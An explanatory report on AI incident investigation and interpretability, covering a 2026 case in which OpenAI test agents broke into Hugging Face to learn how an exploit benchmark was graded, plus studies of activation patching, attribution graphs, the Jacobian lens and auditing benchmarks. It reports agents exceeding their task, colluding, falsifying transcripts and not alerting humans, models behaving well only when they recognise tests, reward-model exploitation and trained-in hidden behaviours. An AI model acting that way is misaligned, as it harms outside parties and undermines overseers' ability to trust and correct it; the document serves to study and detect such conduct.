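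AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents*, a set of guides still in an early version, states the principle that "findings are rates, not facts" and recommends treating a model's answers about an incident as evidence to examine rather than as testimony.

The investigator should also try an edit that ought to make no difference, such as changing the supplier's phone number. If that lowers the rate as well, the agent may be sensitive to any change in the page. The result also depends on where the replays start. Replays that begin just before the order test the effect of the page given everything the agent had already done, while replays that begin at the nurse's request can include runs in which the agent never reaches that page.

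Rare mistakes are much harder to study this way, because a few dozen replays may not contain a single case.

An incident can also have several causes. Requiring a person to approve any order above a certain size might stop every mistaken order, even if the page stays the same. The supplier can fix the page and the hospital can add the approval requirement, but the replays can't show which of them should have acted.

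Replays can also help distinguish a mistake from a deliberate violation. If the agent orders correctly once the page is clear, it probably made a mistake. An agent that keeps breaking a rule after the investigator has restated it plainly probably didn't misunderstand it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this kind of inquiry model forensics, and argues that it should follow whenever someone catches a model doing something alarming. The paper notes that researchers who looked more closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found harmless explanations.

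### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face's own analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Those records could show what the agents did on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI first said that the agents did this to steal the solutions to a test.

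OpenAI then let outsiders examine its own records. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company over three visits. They had access to about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

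The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string called a flag. The test's creators estimate that about 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to complete this way, which they did not intend. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that weren't supposed to be able to communicate. About 1,200 of them used an internal software store as a message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

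#### What the agents were after

Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grading worked, rather than to steal answers.

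The direct evidence for this motive is weaker than it looks. GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released OpenAI model, read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 of them as interested in the grader, but also labeled 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' runs. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it picked the grader for about 60% and solutions or runs for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

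What the agents already had is better evidence. They could produce every flag, and many were confident that their tasks were impossible, so stolen answers would have been of limited use. Information about the grader would have been valuable to all of them. Some agents had no clear plan. The first to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers, for example, wrote only that other agents' records might contain something new.

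The transcripts also make it hard to attribute the attack to a misunderstanding of the rules. Agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task. To justify continuing, one wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. A scan of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

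#### What the transcripts could not settle

METR thinks the impossible tasks contributed to the attack by giving agents a reason to look for ways to cheat. This is plausible, but the data can't show how large the effect was. OpenAI selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the message board or the break-in, so they leave out the tens of thousands of agents that were involved in neither. Suppose 80% of the agents on the message board had impossible tasks. That would be strong evidence for METR's view if the figure were 30% among agents that stayed off the board, but no evidence if it were also 80%.

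Investigators could have tested this by rerunning the same agents with only solvable tasks, without the shared software store, or with an accurate description of the grading. But about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that METR could not query. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so its own researchers couldn't use it either.

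The model's training may also partly explain why the agents followed one another's requests so readily. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. The investigation's agreed scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI removed some details about the main model's training from the published report.

Parts of the record were also missing. OpenAI had replaced the software store on 6 July, which erased an earlier message board. The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but not for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate when each action happened. They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the actions that had sent them, and concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. The agents had falsified parts of about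 7% of the transcripts, though every case METR found was a small, obvious test. A large share of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why.

Three people could not have read all this in six days. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and even at one million each, 1,300 of them would take one person around 30 working years to read. The investigators therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, which took about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI.

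Those AI analysts made serious errors. One left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent had submitted harmful code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. METR noticed no lies in its analysis but isn't confident it would have caught them.

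These problems affect some findings more than others. The message count and the order of the main events come from records the investigators could cross-check. The breakdown of motives depends on an AI reader whose labels nobody checked closely. The conclusion that agents rarely tried to hide from humans is also uncertain, because it depends on the same reader finding every important exception.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought. METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, these cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions. It took no payment. It acknowledges that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its editing decisions, but it stands by the conclusions.

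### The access METR wants

METR had already called for independent investigations in July, before its visits to OpenAI. It had counted 44 incidents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder lists the access that METR considered necessary, and its August report shows how much of this it got:

| What METR asked for | What it had in August |
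|---|---|
| Permission to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to rebuild the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| For the deepest investigations, models retrained without parts of the data | Outside the agreed scope |

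Access to the main model would probably have helped most. The investigators already had plenty of material about what the agents wrote and did, but they could not change one condition and see whether the attack still happened.

Investigators could look for earlier causes of the behaviour by searching the training data and retraining the model. If agents had often earned rewards in training for getting around a grader, a search might find those episodes. Retraining the model without them would show whether they caused the behaviour. Retraining would require far more computing power than replays, and METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

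### What European law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and major changes, and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 places the same duty on organisations that use the systems.

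The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The hospital's purchasing agent would probably not count as high-risk, so even after those dates these articles would not require the hospital to keep logs.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice under which they would report the chain of events, as far as they can reconstruct it, and an analysis of its root causes. A developer that has deleted its transcripts could report much less of this.

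Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 mostly describes what logs are for rather than what they must contain. It lists required contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. The article does not mention activations or chains of thought.

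A recruitment system could therefore probably comply by recording when it ranked each applicant, which data and version it used, and what the result was. A regulator could learn from these records that rankings changed after an update, but not what changed inside the model. A company also only has to keep logs that it controls. An employer that uses a hosted model never receives the model's activations and often gets only a summary of its reasoning.

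## How is a behaviour explained from a model's internal activity?

An internal trace records the model's activity between a prompt and its answer, which a log leaves out, but the numbers in the trace have no labels. An engineer who wants to explain one refusal still has to find out which numbers affected it.

A probe alone cannot explain a behaviour, because the model may never use the information the probe finds. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, but writing this sequence takes no planning. Researchers therefore have to change the information inside the model and check whether the output changes.

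### Activation patching on one pair of prompts

The simplest way to do this is activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, applied it to rhyming couplets. In one prompt, the first line of the poem ends with "She felt a sudden sense of fright". A second prompt is identical except that the last word is "fear". The model has to write the next line, and the procedure tests where it stores the rhyme:

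1. Run the model on the "fright" prompt many times and count how often its line rhymes with "fear".
2. Run it on the "fear" prompt and store the residual stream at one layer and one token position.
3. Run the "fright" prompt again, but replace the vector at that layer and position with the stored one. Let the model compute everything afterwards as usual.
4. Count the rhymes with "fear" again.

Suppose 2% of lines rhyme with "fear" after the "fright" prompt, 80% do after the "fear" prompt, and 60% do after the patch. The share of the difference that the patch transfers is

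effect = (patched − original) / (other prompt − original) = (0.60 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) ≈ 0.74

In one of Ma and Rui's patched runs, the model continued the "fright" line with "and hoped that someone would appear". The prompt and the weights stayed the same, so the new vector caused the change.

They also checked whether any disturbance to the model would have the same effect. Replacing the vector with zeros, or with a vector from a sentence about the weather, produced almost no rhymes with the other word.

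Ma and Rui compared two positions, the last word of the first line and the line break after it. These are the shares of completions that switched to the other rhyme when they patched every layer at one position:

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Probes at the line break predicted the coming rhyme well in the largest model of each of the three families, but patching shows that only Gemma-3-27B uses the line break to prepare the rhyme. The other two keep drawing on the rhyme word itself as they write. Someone with only the probe results could have concluded that all three models use the line break this way.

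The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions each. When Ma and Rui patched Gemma-3-27B at its most effective single layer, the success rate ranged from 40% to 90% depending on the pair. The contrast between models is too large for this variation to explain, but the exact percentages may change with more prompts.

Patching components one at a time can also miss a cause that several of them share. The attention part of each layer consists of heads, which copy information from earlier positions. Replacing the output of any single head at Gemma-3-27B's line break had no measurable effect, and replacing the three that attended most to the rhyme word had almost none. Replacing five at once switched the rhyme in 46% of completions.

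### Splitting activations into features

Patching shows where a model holds the information it uses, but not what the rest of the vector represents. In Gemma-3-27B, each residual-stream vector has 5,376 numbers, and we learn little about what the vector represents by reading them one by one. Even neurons, the individual units inside an MLP, often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers think this happens because models represent more concepts than they have neurons.

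A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate these concepts. It rewrites a vector of activations, h, as a much longer list of features, z, nearly all of which are zero for any given token, and then rebuilds the original from that list:

z = f(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here f sets low values to zero, and training chooses the weights W and constants b to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

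The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second, using many features at once. Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts the features should represent. After training, they label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and checking which output tokens it makes more likely.

An autoencoder describes a model's activations at one point, but doesn't show how the model calculated them. For that, researchers use a transcoder, which has the same structure but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. The transcoder can therefore replace the MLP, whose neurons are mostly hard to interpret, with features that people can understand.

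Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a cross-layer transcoder for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which each feature can contribute to every later layer. About 235 of its 30 million features were active on an average token. Researchers label the features using their own judgement. In one analysis, the team grouped several features under Michael Jordan, although one of them responded more strongly to the word "synergy".

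### How an attribution graph is made

An attribution graph shows how features combined to produce one output token. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues first replace all of a model's MLPs with the transcoder. In a test on a small 18-layer model, the replacement model's top prediction for the next token matched the original's only half the time. The test excluded tokens that the original model predicted incorrectly or with more than 80% confidence.

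To study one prompt, the researchers then make two corrections. They cancel the transcoder's errors by adding "error nodes" that nobody can interpret, and they copy the attention patterns and some scaling factors from the original run. Because the error nodes supply everything that was missing, the corrected replacement must give exactly the same output as the original. The match is therefore no evidence that the two work in the same way.

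With those parts fixed, every connection between features is simple multiplication and addition. If feature s has activation aₛ and its connection to feature t has weight w, its contribution is

A(s → t) = aₛ × w

If a feature for Texas had an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it would add 2 to that feature's input. These contributions are the edges of the graph, and its nodes are the features, the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the possible outputs.

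Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so software removes the less important ones. It first rescales the inputs to each node so that their sizes add up to 1. It can then measure a node's influence on the output by multiplying the values along each path and adding up all the paths:

B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A now holds the rescaled edges. Suppose "Texas" provides 40% of the input to "say Austin", which provides 50% of the input to the output, and "Texas" also provides 10% directly. Its total influence is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1, or 0.3. Pruning usually cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten, at the cost of about 20% of the behaviour explained. In one graph, cutting the nodes from 236 to 55 lowered a measure of completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

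The researchers sort the remaining nodes into groups by hand, and the resulting diagram is a hypothesis about the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) tests one such diagram, for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "Austin". In the diagram, "Dallas" leads to "Austin" partly through "Texas" and partly by a more direct path. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised an association between Dallas and Austin, changing the state should not have produced the capital of California.

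Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence that graphs predicted between pairs of features with the effect of switching the first feature off. Across many pairs, the rank correlation was 0.72. The graphs therefore help predict what an intervention will do, but researchers still need to run the intervention to confirm it.

### Planning a rhyme

The best-known use of attribution graphs is a study of a couplet by Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Tracing back from "rabbit", Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

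They then suppressed the "rabbit" feature, and the model rewrote the line so that it led naturally to "habit". They also suppressed both candidates and activated a feature for "green" at each position in turn. This affected the final word only at the line break, which makes it unlikely that the intervention was simply forcing the word into the text.

The planned word also influences the words before it. The "rabbit" features contributed to the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit, and suppressing them changed that part of the line. When the researchers inserted either "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, inserting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green." Inserting "rabbit" once produced "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature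 represents the animal as well as the word.

Inserting a word at the line break shows that the model can write towards it. Suppressing a word that the model had already represented there is better evidence that the model does this without intervention. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed some of these features or the model doesn't always plan.

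### A stricter definition of planning

Lindsey and colleagues studied a closed model. Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same ability to plan ahead in open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word meets two conditions. The representation must cause the model to write that word (forward planning), and it must also cause the model to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning).

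*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) also requires an effect on the words in between, but any change to even one of them counts. This requirement is easier to meet because the change doesn't have to make the planned word fit better.

Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". A model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. In its graph, a feature for "accountant" contributed to features promoting "an".

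Switching off the features for the planned word made the models worse at choosing "an". Multiplying those features by five greatly improved the models that had failed at this, while multiplying random features did not help. Neither switching off nor multiplying the planned word's features had much effect when the right answer was "a", probably because "a" is so common that the models choose it by default.

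Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the vector for "accountant" just happens to push the output towards "an" directly. They changed the planned-word features while holding all the others fixed. The effect became much weaker, so most of it must pass through other features, as the graph suggested.

Couplets gave a different result. The researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and activated those of another rhyme. In the larger models, about 40% of lines then ended in the new rhyme, but the words before it suited it no better than the original wording did. When the researchers removed the last word and had the model finish the line again, it was just as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original wording as after the changed wording. The models seem to write most of the line first and use the earlier rhyme only near the end.

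The Qwen models therefore met the first condition but mostly failed the second. In a small minority of couplets, they prepared a short phrase such as "in the night". This fits Ma and Rui's finding that Qwen models rely on the rhyme word and not on a plan at the line break. Claude 3.5 Haiku prepared much more of the line. A forecaster who has found planning in one model can't assume that another model that rhymes equally well plans the same way.

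### Turning activations into words

Reading an attribution graph takes expertise, so researchers have also trained language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences. In LatentQA, a method from 2024, researchers give the model under study a prompt containing an instruction, such as to answer like a pirate, and record its activations. They insert these activations into a second model and train it to answer questions about them, such as what style the reply will have. They know the correct answers because they wrote the instructions. Activation oracles, introduced in 2025, are trained on more kinds of tasks, including guessing the text around the position the activations came from.

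An investigator could use such a system to ask why the hospital's agent ordered too many gloves. It might answer that the agent wanted a bulk discount, even if the activations showed only that the text was about gloves and prices, because a language model can fill gaps with a plausible guess. The investigator should therefore ask the same question with activations from an unrelated run. If the answer doesn't change, it came from the question. Comparing the answer with one from a model given only the transcript would show whether the activations added anything. To establish that wanting a discount caused the order, the investigator would have to change the corresponding activations and rerun the agent.

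Researchers can also train another model to rebuild the activations from the description. A good reconstruction shows that the description contains much of the information in the activations, but some details may still be false, because the rebuilding model can learn to ignore invented ones.

A method from Anthropic in July 2026 avoids invented sentences by producing only a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. It is based on how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer, at the same position and all later ones. The researchers average this effect over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

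J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The matrix J converts activations from the middle of the model into an approximation of their average effect at the end. The model's own output step then turns this into a score for each word in the vocabulary:

scores = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Here norm rescales the vector, and W is the matrix the model uses to choose its next token. The highest-scoring words are the ones these activations would, on average, make the model more likely to write, now or later.

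When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the model counted, though neither word was in the prompt or the answer. On other prompts, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code, or had identified search results as an attempt to plant instructions. The researchers also suppressed the part of the activations that the lens can read. The model still wrote fluently but did poorly on more complex reasoning, so these representations affect what it can do.

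The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. Its output is a list of words, not an explanation, so the reader has to work out how the words are connected and could easily invent an explanation. For example, if "fake" appears while an agent reads an invoice, the agent may have detected that the invoice is fraudulent, or it may have recognised that the whole task is a test.

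### When internal evidence changes the verdict

The difference between a fake invoice and a fake task matters most in tests of a model's behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues used the lens in Anthropic's alignment evaluations, which check whether a model misbehaves in situations that might lead it to. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the model's internal activity, which suggests that it had recognised the test. Its good behaviour might then have depended on knowing that the situation wasn't real.

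To check, the researchers removed those representations and ran the tests again. In some cases the model then behaved maliciously, although it had behaved well in the original transcripts. This suggests that it had behaved well partly because it recognised the test.

The model might not behave this badly with real users, because they use the unaltered model. Removing a concept such as "fictional" could also interfere with judgements unrelated to tests. Removing a similar number of unrelated concepts is an important control, because it shows whether the change in behaviour is specific to recognising the test.

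All of this also comes from Anthropic, which built the model and developed the lens. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) is an outside commentary by two neuroscientists. It is based on several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers while Anthropic's paper was still changing, partly in response to the neuroscientists' questions. The commentary is useful scrutiny, but it doesn't independently repeat the experiment. Outsiders can't do that on Claude without the weights, though they can try the lens on open models.

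In a clearer case, the researchers knew the truth in advance. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. After naming some top law schools, the model ended with a reminder to vote, or to call 911 on witnessing a crime, in 98% of 50 samples.

Features related to reward-model biases were active inside the model in every conversation between a user and an assistant, whatever the subject, although in the transcript the reminders look like an odd habit connected with the law. Suppressing these features reduced the share of endings with either reminder to 6%. The same features helped explain why the model added an unwanted rhyme after a poem, but they explained much less of its habit of recommending chocolate as a soup ingredient. For that habit, the graph showed stronger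 pathways that had little to do with these features, so similar-looking oddities can have partly different causes even in a model trained for one purpose.

Internal evidence can also contradict a model's account of its own method. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59, and its explanation described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Its graph showed one set of features estimating the sum at around 92 and another determining that it ended in 5. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which kept the correct tens digit and ended in 8, as doubling the 9 would. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although doubling the 6 would have given 92, so the graph explains the method well but not perfectly.

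### Where these explanations fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Part of the reason is that the replacement leaves so much out. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of about 22%, and error nodes have no inputs in the graph, so nobody can trace what caused them. The graphs also don't explain the attention patterns, so they can show what information moved from one word to another but not why.

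This makes a clean result hard to interpret. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the method would find such a goal a quarter of the time. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance falls only to

(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7%

even if the method never raises a false alarm. Lindsey and colleagues make the same point without numbers, and say that finding no problem should change an assessment of a dangerous model only modestly.

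Two graphs can also explain the same output in different ways. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder that works one layer at a time produced a path through seven successive Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged them into features at the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that it hides the steps if the original model builds up its answer over several layers, as it may. Completeness scores won't always settle which graph to use. In one example, the cross-layer graph scored 0.80 and the layer-by-layer one 0.78. The Jacobian lens has a related problem. It has more word directions than the residual stream has dimensions, so the same activations can be a mixture of many different sets of words, and the researchers had to choose how many words to allow.

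An intervention can rule out some of these alternatives, but it may also push the model into a state that it would never reach on its own. Lindsey and colleagues had to set the synonym features to six times their usual strength to make Claude 3.5 Haiku give a synonym instead of an opposite. Hanna and Ameisen searched manually for the settings they used to change rhymes. An intervention at an extreme strength shows that a feature can affect the output, but it is weaker evidence of how much the feature did so in the original run.

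The choice of prompts also limits what case studies can show. Lindsey and colleagues describe theirs as successes and as a biased sample, so the studies can establish that a mechanism exists in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not how often the model uses it. Measuring that would require a random sample of prompts and a count of failures, as in their test on 25 poems.

Long outputs are the biggest obstacle to explaining what agents do. An attribution graph explains one token, so a 1,000-token answer has 1,000 possible graphs, and even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) notes that many mechanistic studies look only at the next token, whereas people use models to write many tokens at a time. The method suits rhymes because one word shows whether the plan succeeded, but a decision to deceive a user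 may be spread over a whole paragraph, with no single word to trace back from.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing back from a direction in the activations that represents the whole action, such as refusing, and note that little past work has tried this. Researchers would first have to find such a direction and show that it affects behaviour.

An investigator could also combine graphs with the resampling that Kortukov and colleagues used. If an agent's chance of deleting a folder jumps from 10% to 80% after one sentence, the investigator could trace only that sentence. But no single graph will explain the deletion if the chance rises by one percentage point in each of 70 sentences.

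## Do interpretability tools predict behaviour better than observation alone?

Interpretability tools can identify features that affect a model's output, but in one test, such a tool helped an AI investigator less than a tool that didn't look inside the model. The investigator had to discover that researchers had trained a model to be sceptical of laws regulating AI. It succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with an ordinary chat interface, and in 8 of 16 when it could also see which sparse-autoencoder features were active inside the model. It succeeded in 15 of 16 with a tool that wrote the opening words of the model's replies in many different ways and had no access to the internals.

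*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports this case. Better questioning was enough to find the behaviour, though someone who saw only the first two results would probably have concluded that finding it required looking inside the model.

### Why the budgets have to match

A fair comparison gives auditors with and without the interpretability tool the same number of questions, the same help writing them and the same time to think about the answers. Otherwise the auditors with the tool may do better because of the extra resources that came with it. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls a related problem the elicitation confounder. If an auditor could have learned about a behaviour by asking the model, an apparent gain from internal access may only reflect better questioning.

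They also prove a limit on how much a tool can add. Let D be the questions and answers an observer has already seen, V any explanation the model has given, W the tool's output, X a new question and Y the model's answer to it. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets, who also sees the new question, then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

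The term I is conditional mutual information. It measures how much, on average, the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the next answer for someone who already has the earlier answers, the explanation and the new question. A tool can improve the best possible predictions only if it provides information about the next answer that those three don't.

The limit is loose. A gain of five percentage points requires at least 2 × 0.05², or 0.005, nats of information, which is less than 1% of the information in a coin toss. The limit also applies only to perfect predictors. A real investigator can miss a pattern in the answers, so a tool might help by drawing attention to it without adding new information.

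### Ten answers and a planted rule

Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, to follow secret rules. Each copy answered one kind of yes-or-no question: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request to an AI system violated a policy. Every question listed ten facts, and the rule used one to four of them.

A third of the copies learned to explain their real rule, a third learned to give a false explanation based on unrelated facts, and the rest learned only to answer. To get an explanation, the researchers wrote "yes, because" or "no, because" and let the model continue.

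GPT-5.1 then received ten randomly chosen questions with the model's answers, plus at most one other source of information, and wrote a guess at the rule. GPT-4.1 applied that guess to 90 other questions. Every method used the same ten answers, so any difference in results came from the extra source.

In one of the simplest cases, the rule was to buy a car if it was used. The model answered yes for a used white 2016 BMW with 450 horsepower, priced at $37,259. It had not learned to explain itself, and wrote nothing after "yes, because". The logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to its intermediate layers, showed words such as "yes" in the later layers. The sparse autoencoder features were about the condition of items, but also about BMWs and car safety.

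Gradient attribution was more useful. It calculates how strongly a small change to each part of the input would shift the balance between yes and no. A refined version called relevance patching gave the car's condition a score of 7.85, its price 6.82, its year 4.80 and its colour 0.91. Condition, the correct fact, scored highest by a small margin, and GPT-5.1 could compare the scores across all ten cars.

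Finding a rule this simple hardly requires internal access. A fact with two equally likely values has a 1 in 512 chance, or 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, of matching ten yes-or-no answers by coincidence, in either direction. With three answers, the chance is 1 in 4, and several wrong rules will probably fit. This helps explain why relevance patching's lead over observation alone was about ten points with three answers when explanations were absent or false, and shrank as the number of answers grew.

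These are the percentages of new answers that each method predicted correctly, with margins of error of about two points:

| Information added to the ten answers | No explanation | Faithful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
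| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Reading the explanations worked at least as well as any internal method when the explanations were faithful. When they were absent or false, the two gradient methods added about three to five points, while the logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable gain.

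Zhong and colleagues think the other tools mostly show what a model represents about the question rather than which facts it uses to decide. A feature for BMWs is active whenever the text mentions a BMW, even if the brand has no effect on the answer. They tested this on five facts in the car questions. Whether a fact belonged to the rule explained a further 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores, but only about 2% of the variation in logit lens scores. Nearly half of the variation in logit lens scores depended on which fact was being scored.

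Knowing which facts matter isn't enough to predict the answers. Without explanations, relevance patching raised the F1 score for naming the right facts from 61.6% to 78.4%, but prediction accuracy rose by only 4.7 points. Rules with four facts have 16 branches, so ten answers leave at least six unobserved. For these rules, every method scored between 57% and 61%.

The researchers also obtained part of the gradient methods' gain without internal access, using a simple program. It generated 200,000 possible decision rules, discarded those that contradicted the ten answers, and made predictions by taking a vote across the rest. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions, about the same as gradient attribution. The program had an advantage because the form of the rules was built into it, but its scores still suggest that GPT-5.1 did not use some of the information in the answers.

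An auditor who could choose the questions might also have done better. With 11 questions, each changing one fact about the BMW, the auditor could find out which single changes reverse the answer. A change to a number, such as the price, would have to be large enough to cross the rule's threshold. Gradient attribution estimates something similar from inside the model. Zhong and colleagues used only random questions and suggest adaptive ones as a next step.

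### Finding a behaviour without knowing what to look for

Pando tells the investigator what kind of decision to study, but real auditors often don't know what they are looking for. AuditBench is closer to their situation. Its 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

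Sheshadri and colleagues trained half the models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated a target behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown that behaviour.

Many of these models readily confessed, so the researchers trained them to stop. They trained some only on replies with the confession removed. For others they used a method called KTO, which also penalised the original confessions and worked better. They combined two ways of training each behaviour with two ways of preventing confessions, producing four models per behaviour.

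The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat freely with the model and use one additional tool, and after writing 25,000 tokens it made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on every model with every tool. These are some of the overall success rates:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
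| Continuing many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Writing many messages as if the model were the user | 53.2% |
| Continuing many replies from chosen opening words | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without automatic prompt-writing | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, the automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty through its activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box, but they used a second model to write up to 100 varied prompts at a time. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than chat. Haiku never used the plain text-completion tool in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

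The value of white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training, the tools made almost no difference. On models with KTO training, they lowered success by three or four percentage points. Activation oracles and one form of steering did best. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

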